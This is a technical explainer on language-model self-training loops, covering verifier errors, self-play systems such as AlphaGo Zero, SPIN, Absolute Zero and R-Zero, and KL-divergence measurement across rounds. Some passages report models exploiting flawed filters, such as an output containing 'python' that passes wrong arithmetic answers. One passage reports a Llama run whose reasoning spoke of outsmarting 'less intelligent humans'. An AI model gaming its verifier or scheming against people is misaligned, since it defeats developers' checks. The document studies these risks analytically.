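Suppose training rewards log-probability and penalises KL divergence from the current model with equal weight. The exact solution squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the running example, treating each correct method and each wrong answer as a single output. The wrong answers are either 75 with a probability of 0.01 each, or one common mistake with a probability of 0.30 and 45 others with 0.01 each.

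| Rounds | Share correct, scattered mistakes | Share correct, one common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 88% | 38% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 29% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 14% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 3% |

In both cases, the model becomes steadily more certain. With a common mistake, accuracy rises at first because squaring removes the rare errors, then falls as the common mistake overtakes the right answer. An experiment that ran for only one round would show just the improvement.

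### On-Policy Self-Training

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, remove human problems as well as human answers. Each round starts from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. Two filters follow:

1. The model solves the question again without seeing its earlier answer, then solves a paraphrase of it. The question stays only if all three answers agree.
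2. The current student (the copy of the model in training) tries the question several times. If it gives the same answer as the generator every time, the question is too easy and is dropped.

The student then sees only the question and writes a solution. A teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, also sees the generated reasoning and answer. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the generated answer serves as a hint to the teacher instead of a text for the student to copy.

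On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this method raised the score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, from 37.5% to 47.7% when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated data reached only 38.3%. The method also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on four benchmarks from 66.7% to 72.7%. However, when Sick and colleagues trained the Gemma model on three domains together, its score on MATH-500 fell by 4.9 points.

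The gain looks like sharpening. Before training, the same Gemma model scored 69.9% on MMLU when allowed to reason first, and training raised that score by only 1.2 points. Most of its gain in quick answers probably came from knowledge it could already reach by reasoning. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify existing knowledge.

The filters account for only about half of the 10.2-point gain, since training without them still added 5.2 points. The hints also don't have to be right. With the filters off and wrong answers substituted for 75% of the generated ones, the model still scored 40.8%, above its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning fell to 33.1%. But the agreement filter measures consistency, so a mistake the model makes every time still gets through. Accuracy peaked at seven rounds and was slightly lower after twelve, and finding that peak required MMLU's answer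 key.

A better-informed teacher does not guarantee a better student either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) analyses training objectives of this general kind and gives an example with an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The teacher is better on average than the student but chooses the mediocre action much less often. Moving the student towards the teacher makes the mediocre action less likely, and some of that probability can go to the bad action.

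### What sets the ceiling

Before most of these experiments were run, people disagreed about what limits such loops. In the LessWrong post *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) considered a model that writes short stories and trains on the best ones. The post argued that the filter sets the upper limit, because improvement stops once the filter rates every story equally good.

In a comment, gwern called this too narrow and proposed asking "where is new information coming from?" The rules of Go let a program generate as much correct information as its computing power allows, so it can keep improving. The grammatical gender of French nouns is arbitrary, so a model that never saw it can't work it out by reasoning. On this view, majority voting works once, by drawing out an ability the model already had, and further rounds make only minor refinements.

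harsimony replied that in a game the opponent acts as the filter. An opponent that moves at random stops being informative once the model always wins. gwern answered that this depends on the learner, because a program that picks up the rules from those games could go on to practise against itself.

The later evidence supports parts of both positions. Song and colleagues' trivia results fit gwern's argument about French nouns, since self-judgement adds almost nothing when the model lacks a fact. Their Sudoku results support harsimony, since the rules are enough to check a solution, though only the largest models could use them. "Once" is slightly too strict, because the gap took two or three rounds to close in Song and colleagues' experiments and On-Policy Self-Training improved for seven. Whether there is anything left to learn depends on the source of information, and the filter affects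 how much of it reaches the training data.

### Random and systematic errors

A filter that uses outside information still makes mistakes, and the effect of repeating them depends on whether they are random or systematic. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the output, such as its format.

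Suppose the filter in the running example accepts every right answer and a random 2% of wrong ones. The model's answers are wrong 75% of the time, so wrong answers that pass make up 1.5% of all its answers. Right answers make up 25%, so the filter accepts 26.5% of all answers, and 5.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If training reproduces the accepted data exactly, the new model is wrong 5.7% of the time. The filter again passes 2% of the wrong answers, which reduces their share of the accepted data to about 0.1%.

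Now suppose the filter instead always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, with a base probability of 0.015, and rejects all others. The wrong share after one round is again 5.7%. But every output of the new model now passes, so the share is still 5.7% after the second round and after every later one. Repetition removes the random errors of a fixed filter and preserves the systematic ones. (A filter retrained on the loop's own output can do worse, because its errors may spread.)

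Rejecting right answers makes the systematic case worse. If the filter also rejects 10% of right answers at random, the share of the wrong kind grows each round, reaching 15% after ten rounds and more than half after 27. If the filter always rejects the unusual method, perhaps because of its notation, that method disappears in the first round.

Real training is less tidy, but random filter errors mostly slow it down. If a filter accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the ratio of wrong to right answers is multiplied by ρ⁺/(1 − ρ⁻) each round, so it shrinks whenever *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is above zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests *J* in online RL by randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that, with *J* at 0.3, its model solved about 15% or 16% of problems, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% under perfect verdicts.

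Developers who know a verifier's error rates can correct for its random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − ρ⁺)/*J*, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers accepted, ρ⁻ is the share of right answers rejected, and *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, Qwen and Llama models trained with this correction performed nearly as well as models trained on error-free rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that such corrections have not been tested on errors that a model can learn to exploit.

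Those errors can ruin a model's accuracy. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, described in the survey, the filter for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong outputs containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct filter. The running example suggests how a small flaw can have such a large effect. On a harder problem, where right answers have a probability of only 0.001, the same always-accepted mistake makes up 94% of the accepted data. If the mistake works on every problem, the model can learn it from the hard ones and use it on the easy ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) applies a similar test to voting by checking whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component.

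Developers cannot tell the two filters in the example apart by auditing the base model's outputs, because each filter accepts exactly 2% of the wrong answers. When they check the next model's outputs, the filter with random errors still accepts 2% of the wrong answers, but the filter with the systematic flaw accepts all of them.

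## Self-play: when the model also supplies the opponent or the problems

Most of the loops described so far use a fixed supply of problems and judge each output as a whole. In self-play, the model supplies its own opponent in a game or writes the problems it then tries to solve, so the supply never runs out. The strongest game-playing systems also train the model on individual moves. They use search to look ahead through possible moves and their consequences, find a better choice at each move, and teach the model to imitate it.

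### Expert iteration

Imitation learning normally needs an expert who is good enough to imitate. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for cases where no such expert exists. Their method pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow tree search, the expert. The network looks at a position and gives each move a probability. The search tries out many continuations before it settles on a move. One round has four steps:

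1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. The developers train a new apprentice to reproduce those proportions.
4. The new apprentice guides the search in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

The gain from a round depends on how much the search improves on the network and how closely the next network matches the search.

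Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a hexagonal grid. They began with a plain search that knew only the rules and judged moves by playing random games to the end. A network trained on its choices became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used this network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the number of simulated games in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

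After more rounds, the networks alone were beating search-based experts from earlier in training. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, with 10,000 search iterations per move on each side. (MoHex 2.0 was stronger, but Anthony and colleagues could not get a copy to test.)

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, an older method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it. The usual improvement step considers one action at a time, whereas expert iteration uses search to look several moves ahead. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI safely, alternates similarly but replaces the search with people who have AI assistants.

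### What search adds to filtering

A filter that keeps won games also uses the rules, since the rules determine who won. But it keeps or discards each game as a whole, and it can only evaluate moves that the network played.

Suppose that in some position the network plays a usual move with probability 0.99 and a rare move with probability 0.01. The usual move leads to a win 50% of the time, and the rare move 75% of the time. If the developers collect many games from this position and keep only the wins, the rare move appears in 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.495), or about 1.5%, of the games they keep. Training on those games raises the rare move's probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

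Now suppose they use a search like the one in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program discussed below. For each simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

- *Q*(*a*) is the average result found so far for move *a*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It is 0 for a move that the search has not tried.
- *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move.
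- *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N* is the total for all moves.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second term grows for a neglected move as the search tries the others, so even a move with a probability of 1% eventually gets tried. With *c* = 1 and accurate evaluations, the search tries the usual move about 99 times before it tries the rare one. It then finds that the rare move is worth 0.5 instead of 0 and keeps choosing it. After 1,600 simulations, the search has spent about 94% of them on the rare move, and the network trains towards that figure. Filtering would need about 18 rounds to reach it.

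The extra information comes from applying the rules to positions that the network would seldom have reached on its own, and getting it takes 1,600 simulations per move. Its quality depends on the network's evaluations. If the network badly underrates the positions that follow a rare move, the search will stop exploring that move. AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem by training its evaluations on the results of finished games, which the rules determine.

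In self-play, a player can learn to exploit its current opponent instead of learning to play well. Anthony and colleagues saw no such instability in their runs. They attribute this to the search, which explores several replies to each move it recommends.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first version of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned from the moves of human experts before it improved through self-play. It defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then left out the human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used what amounts to expert iteration, which they had developed independently.

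AlphaGo Zero's network produces two outputs for each position: a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of the final result. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *z* is the actual result of the game and π(*a*) is the probability that the search recommends for move *a*. The second term is the standard loss for imitation training, with the search in place of a human demonstrator. A new network took over the generation of games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. This check kept the program from getting weaker, but it did nothing to keep its play close to anyone else's.

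The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between versions. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat leading professionals 60–0 online) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

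AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. The match does not isolate the effect of the human games, however, because Master also used handcrafted features of the position.

For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in human games, mostly by amateurs. They tested how often each network's first choice matched a professional's move. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of professional moves. AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0% after three days of self-play, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days. Yet when both used search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

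How often a network picks the same move as a human is a poor measure of how closely its play resembles human play. A network that had never seen a human game came within three to five percentage points of one trained to imitate human moves. Many positions probably have one clearly good move, which any strong player will find. The test positions also came from human games, so they exclude the positions that AlphaGo Zero's own preferences would have led to. AlphaGo Zero's larger network matched professionals' moves more often than its smaller one, despite much more training without human games.

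The paper is less clear about how well the networks predicted who would win professional games. According to its text, the human-trained network did better, but its table shows a larger error for that network (0.207, compared with 0.177 and 0.180 for the two self-play networks).

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences from professional human play, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

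Some human input remained. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, and the board's shape and symmetries. They also took the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search settings on a preliminary run.

The gap of more than 2,000 Elo points between the last two rows of the table matters for anyone measuring a self-trained system, because the network's probabilities only reflect how it plays without search, and the strongest play came from combining the network with search.

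AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and *Policy Gradient Search* describes its play in all three games as superhuman. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played against, examined 70 million. AlphaZero's strength came from choosing which positions to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026) accepts that such programs reason beyond the human level in board games, but adds that nobody knows how similar their thinking is to ours.

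### SPIN: self-play towards human answers

Chen and colleagues applied the idea of an opponent to language models in 2024 with Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN. SPIN needs a set of prompts with human answers. In each round, the current model writes its own answer to every prompt, and training teaches a new model to prefer the human answer. The new model then writes the answers for the next round, so the opponent is always the previous version of the model.

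For a prompt *x* with human answer *y* and model answer *y*′, training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−λ [ log (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y* | *x*)) − log (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*′ | *x*) / *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*′ | *x*)) ]))

Here *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the previous model, which wrote the self-generated answers; *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training; and λ controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. Both fractions are density ratios. The loss falls as *p*<sub>θ</sub> makes the human answer more probable, relative to *p*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the self-generated answer less probable.

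At the start of a round the two models are identical. The model's own answers therefore contribute nothing on average to the first training step, which points in the same direction as ordinary imitation of the human answers. If the model already gives every answer the same probability that people do, this step is zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only at the human distribution, assuming the model can represent it.

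SPIN therefore moves a model towards its human demonstrations, including their mistakes, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no demonstrations. If people get a problem wrong 30% of the time, a model at SPIN's stopping point does too.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The answers used as the human examples came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment supports the method, but it moved the model towards another model's answers rather than people's.

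### Models that set their own problems

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues' system, one language model supplies its own problems and has no opponent. It acts as both a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out one of these from the others. In the simplest type, the proposer writes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program to get the true output, and the solver has to predict that output. In the hardest type, the solver sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

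Without a suitable reward, the proposer could keep writing trivial or impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues let the solver try each task several times and reward the proposer with 1 minus the share of successful attempts, except that the reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver. It has no interpreter to supply the answers, so the Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. If *p* is the share of the Solver's attempts that agree with that answer, the Challenger's basic reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, with a deduction for questions that resemble each other. The two rewards favour different problems:

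| Share of successful attempts (Absolute Zero) or of attempts that agree with the majority (R-Zero) | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Challenger's basic reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks at the edge of what the solver can do. R-Zero gives the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's attempts split evenly. A right-or-wrong reward also varies most on these questions, so the Solver has the most to learn from them. But the Solver's answers may also split because a question is ambiguous or because the Solver is confused, so the Challenger can get the full reward for an ambiguous question.

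Both systems improved their models' scores on problems written by people. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 10.2 points across programming and mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero added 6.49 points to the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of these gains may come from sharpening.

R-Zero also reports that its labels became less accurate as the Challenger wrote harder questions. The share of majority answers that were correct, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Absolute Zero's interpreter prevents this decline for programming tasks, but it does not check the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In a run with a Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found reasoning about outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

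On-Policy Self-Training (Sick et al., 2026) avoids some of R-Zero's problems because its agreement filter removes most questions that the model writes but answers inconsistently. Wrong answers still pass the filter when the model gives them consistently.

All these systems learn from human material during pretraining. Absolute Zero also uses Python, prompts, three types of task and a reward that people designed, although its only example task at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in its name refers to a much narrower absence of human data than in AlphaGo Zero, whose network started from random weights.

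### Copying a player and copying its improvement

Suppose developers had trained a second network to imitate the moves AlphaGo Zero made after one day of training. The copy might have played about as well as the original did that day, and it would have stayed at that level. The original kept improving because it continued to play, search and update its weights.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) applies this point to language models trained on human writing. Byrnes thinks such a model can imitate what a person knows today, and what the same person knows after a month of studying a subject. He doubts it can imitate the process of learning in a way that would carry over to years of work in an entirely new field.

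Byrnes's main example is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns to predict the moves of a game-playing program while that program improves over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the record of moves. To do so accurately, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other program's weights without changing its own. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would discover the learning algorithm and run it. Byrnes argues that a real transformer chooses from a far narrower set of possibilities.

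One reply in the comments points out that a language model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a conclusion that took many steps of computation can be the starting point for further steps. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that suit how it reads. These notes would provide some of the benefits of learning without changing the weights.

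Byrnes answers that the same weights have to interpret the notes afresh for every new token. He predicts that a model trained on data without any linear algebra, then given several textbooks on it in the prompt, could not build on the subject. He says nobody has run this experiment. Some evidence against his view comes from Laskin and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the learning histories of other programs could improve at new tasks without any change to its weights. Byrnes hesitates to take the result at face value, and the tasks were far simpler than learning a new field.

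The disagreement is about models with frozen weights, whereas a self-training loop keeps updating them. Byrnes accepts that such a loop might learn continually, but the learning would come from the code that collects data and updates the weights, not from imitation. Even if the base model imitates people closely, later rounds of training may not change it the way years of study would change a person.

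## Measuring how far one round moves the model

The effect of one round can be calculated exactly when the filter only accepts or rejects outputs and the trained model produces the accepted outputs in the same proportions as they appeared. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how far filtering alone would move the model.

### An exact yes-or-no filter

Take one problem, and let *p*(*y*) be the old model's probability for output *y* and *a* the filter's acceptance rate. The new model *q* is then the distribution from the E-step, which is the old model conditioned on acceptance:

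*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / *a* if the filter accepts *y*, and 0 if it rejects *y*

All three measures of movement follow from this:

- The density ratio is 1/*a* for every accepted output and 0 for every rejected one, so it never exceeds 1/*a*.
- Every output of the new model has the same log density ratio, so the KL divergence, which is the average, is log(1/*a*).
- The event whose probability changes most is "the filter rejects this output". It falls from 1 − *a* to 0, so the total variation is 1 − *a*.

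In the running example, *a* is 0.25 and the two correct methods end at 0.96 and 0.04. The KL divergence is therefore log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the total variation is 0.75.

| Acceptance rate | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

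The density ratio gives the most useful guarantee. Suppose the base model gives some harmful kind of answer to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the filter keeps a quarter of all attempts, the new model gives that answer at most once in 2,500, even if the filter accepts every instance of it. (This covers one exact round. Limits over many rounds need a separate argument.)

No other model that always passes the filter is closer to the old one in KL divergence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, both prove this. For any model *m* that produces only accepted outputs,

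KL(*m* ‖ *p*) = log(1/*a*) + KL(*m* ‖ *q*)

The last term is the divergence added by changing the proportions among accepted outputs, and it can be very small. A model that always uses the standard method is 1.43 nats from the base model, only 0.04 more than the filtered model. A limit on KL divergence loose enough to allow the filtering will therefore do little to prevent the model from losing the unusual method.

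Shenfeld and colleagues compared training a model on its own correct answers to science questions with training it on outside solutions. Training on its own answers gave the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

Most training stops short of perfect accuracy. Dymetman gives the smallest KL divergence that can raise the share of accepted outputs from *a* to μ:

μ log(μ/*a*) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − *a*))

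Going from 25% to 90% correct on a problem requires a divergence of at least 0.95 nats, and reaching 100% raises that minimum by another 0.43. If developers measure a divergence well above the minimum for the accuracy reached, the model has also changed in ways that the filter did not select for.

### Applying the same filter again

If a round trains the model to match the filtered distribution exactly, every output of the new model passes the same filter. The acceptance rate is then 1, so another round with that filter would move the model by log(1/1) = 0. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal RL update with a right-or-wrong reward also does not change the proportions among correct outputs.

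If a loop keeps moving the model in later rounds, the movement must have another source:

- The developers changed the filter, as Gulcehre and colleagues did when they raised ReST's threshold.
- The model solved problems that had previously contributed no training data.
- Training did not reproduce the accepted data exactly.
- Training on some problems changed the model's answers to others, which is generalisation.

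Inexact training can come from chance alone. If the developers draw 32 samples for the example problem, there is a 72% chance that none of them uses the unusual method. When the method does appear, it is usually overrepresented, so its average share of the accepted data stays near 4%. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the updates, that this kind of noise lowers a model's variety on average even when the average update is zero.

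The network may also be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman built a small example with 27 possible three-token sequences, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not apply the rule directly. The base model passed about 35% of the time. RL with a weak penalty for moving away from the base model put 97% of the probability on one sequence, although nine were valid. Imitating the filtered distribution avoided this collapse, but the best possible imitation passed only 39% of the time, so a second round of the same filter would still reject most of its outputs.

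### Keeping the best of several samples

Some loops draw *n* samples for each problem and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores have no ties and each output is so improbable that the same one almost never appears twice. Let *u* be the share of the old model's outputs that a given output beats, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The old model spreads its outputs evenly over this scale. An output at *u* wins if the other *n* − 1 samples all rank below it, and any of the *n* samples could be the winner, so the density ratio is *n* *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

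KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 4, this is 0.64 nats, and the largest density ratio is 4. A filter that accepts only the top quarter of outputs has the same largest ratio but moves the model 1.39 nats. Best-of-four moves it less because it keeps one sample even when all four are poor.

Researchers often treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when *n*² times the probability of the most likely output is well below 1. Ties and repeated outputs make the true value smaller. If the score in the running example only separates right answers from wrong ones, and ties are broken at random, the best of four samples is right 68% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.41 nats. As *n* grows, the divergence approaches 1.39 nats, whereas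 the formula gives 3.6 at *n* = 100 and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues found a large gap between the formula and the true value for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a model has few likely answers.

An overestimate is safe for someone who only wants an upper limit, but it is misleading when comparing methods, because it makes best-of-*n* appear to move the model further than it does.

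### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Outside such simple cases, developers estimate the divergence by averaging the log density ratio over sampled outputs. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can fall below zero, the minimum for the true divergence. With the two coins from earlier, a single throw that lands tails gives log 0.4, or −0.92, although the true divergence is 0.19.

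*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tests several estimators on GPT-2, a small model, after training it to write positive film reviews. The true divergence was about 6.76. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the plain estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16. A popular alternative adds the old probability divided by the new one, minus 1, to each log ratio, so that no estimate is negative. It averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Rare negative reviews caused the problem because they were likely under the old model but very unlikely under the new one, which makes the added term enormous.

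The best estimator in the test still samples whole texts, but at each position it computes the exact divergence between the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Its estimates are never negative, and their standard deviation was 0.11. Amini and colleagues calculate that it requires little more computation than generating the text.

A better estimator does not solve the problem of rare outputs. Suppose the new model produces a strange answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the old model did so once in a billion. A thousand samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Although the answer has become 100,000 times more likely, it would add only about 0.001 nats to even a perfect estimate. Anyone worried about a particular rare behaviour needs to test for it directly, with prompts likely to bring it out.

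Sampling settings can also make the KL divergence infinite or undefined. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so one model may produce a token that the other never can. For this reason, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. Reports should state whether a figure describes the full distributions or the ones the system samples from.

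### New behaviour and lost behaviour

Which changes KL divergence is most sensitive to depends on which model's outputs it is averaged over. Suppose a behaviour rises from one in a million to 5%, and everything else shrinks in proportion. The divergence is 0.49 nats when averaged over the new model's outputs (reverse KL) and 0.05 nats when averaged over the old model's outputs (forward KL). If the behaviour instead falls from 5% to one in a million, reverse KL is 0.05 nats and forward KL is 0.49. Reverse KL is therefore better for detecting new behaviour, and forward KL for detecting the loss of human behaviour.

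Forward KL is infinite after an exact yes-or-no filter, because the old model produces outputs that the new one never does. For best-of-*n* it is finite, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of *n* − 1 − log *n*. This bound is 1.61 nats for *n* = 4 and 94 nats for *n* = 100, compared with 3.6 nats for reverse KL at *n* = 100. Picking the best of 100 makes no output more than 100 times as likely, which limits reverse KL, but it makes the old model's poorer outputs almost impossible, which raises forward KL.

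Developers estimate forward KL by scoring samples from the old model under both models. They usually have these samples already, because the old model generated the round's candidates, but the estimate must include the rejected candidates too.

In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues reported a figure of 96% for forward KL as a predictor of lost skills, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 80% for total variation. For language models, the figure for forward KL was 71%, which is still useful but leaves a good deal unexplained.

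### What an average can hide

Suppose a loop leaves a model unchanged on 99 of 100 problems and moves it by 6.9 nats on the other, where the filter accepted one output in a thousand. The average over problems is 0.07 nats. A filter that rejected 7% of outputs on every problem would give the same average, but its largest density ratio would be about 1.07 instead of 1,000. Developers should therefore report the largest values across problems along with the mean.

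Plugging an average acceptance rate into the formula also gives the wrong answer. If the filter accepts 90% of outputs on one problem and 10% on another, the average rate of 50% gives 0.69 nats. The true average is 1.20 nats, because the hard problem raises it far more than the easy one lowers it.

Small divergences also add up within a single output. The divergence for a whole solution is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.005 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. The change is spread very unevenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on checkable answers, and found almost no change at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The few positions that did change accounted for the gains in accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained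 model's choices during generation raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base level.

### Distance from the base model and distance from people

All of these figures compare the new model with the old one, so they don't show whether a round moves the model toward people or away from them. Suppose people solving the example problem use the standard method 70% of the time and the unusual method 20% of the time, and get it wrong 10% of the time. The base model gets it wrong 75% of the time. If a round raises the model's accuracy to 95% without changing the ratio between the two methods, the model moves 1.13 nats from the base, but its total variation from people falls from 0.65 to 0.21. If people had behaved exactly like the base model, the same round would have moved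 the model away from them.

Developers can partly check which of these is happening by comparing the two models' losses on human demonstrations. The unknown constant in Lambert's formula for that loss is the same for both models, so it cancels, and the difference between the losses equals the change in forward KL divergence from people. In the example, the loss falls by 0.93 nats, so the model has moved closer to people by this measure. Neither model can have seen the demonstrations in training, and the result holds only for the people and problems the demonstrations represent. A model can also fail this test just by changing its formatting.

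The loss is averaged over human demonstrations, so it mainly detects human behaviour that the model has lost. To detect behaviour that people would hardly ever show, developers would need to know how likely people are to produce the new model's outputs, and nobody has a formula for that. They use the base model's probabilities instead, which are least reliable for outputs unlike anything in its training data.

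## Adding up the rounds: whether a limit on each round limits the total

Developers can often guarantee that no single round moves the model far. That guarantee also limits the total movement under some measures, but not under KL divergence, the measure developers use most.

### Total variation and density ratios

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model to the final one is at most the sum of the distances moved in each round. If each round moves the model by at most 0.05, five rounds move it by at most 0.25. After 20 rounds the bound is 1, the maximum for any two models, so it no longer limits the total.

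A loop can go that far. Suppose each round moves 5 percentage points of probability from the base model's outputs to outputs that the base model never produced. After 20 rounds, the trained model and the base model have no outputs in common. A loop whose rounds partly undo each other would end up much closer to the base model, but both loops could meet the same per-round limit.

An output's final probability divided by its original probability is the product of the ratios from each round. An exact filter that keeps half the outputs can at most double the probability of any output, so 20 rounds can multiply it by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. If the base model gives some harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, then after 14 rounds this limit no longer rules out the model giving that answer every time, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000.

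The rounds reach the full factor only if the filter gets stricter, because repeating the same exact filter does nothing. The filter does get stricter if each round keeps the better-rated half of the current model's outputs. After 20 exact rounds, the model produces only the best-rated millionth of what the base model would have produced. Finding one such output by sampling from the base model would take about a million attempts, whereas the loop generates only two candidates per kept output in each round. A mild filter is therefore little reassurance if developers apply it many times.

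### Why KL divergences do not add

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the final model's divergence from the base model can exceed the sum of the divergences between rounds. Suppose the base model gives a bad output with probability one in a billion. The first round raises this to 0.01 and the second raises it to 0.1, while the probabilities of all other outputs shrink in proportion. The model diverges from its predecessor by 0.15 nats in the first round and 0.14 in the second, which add up to about 0.3. But the final model diverges from the base model by 1.75 nats, almost six times as much.

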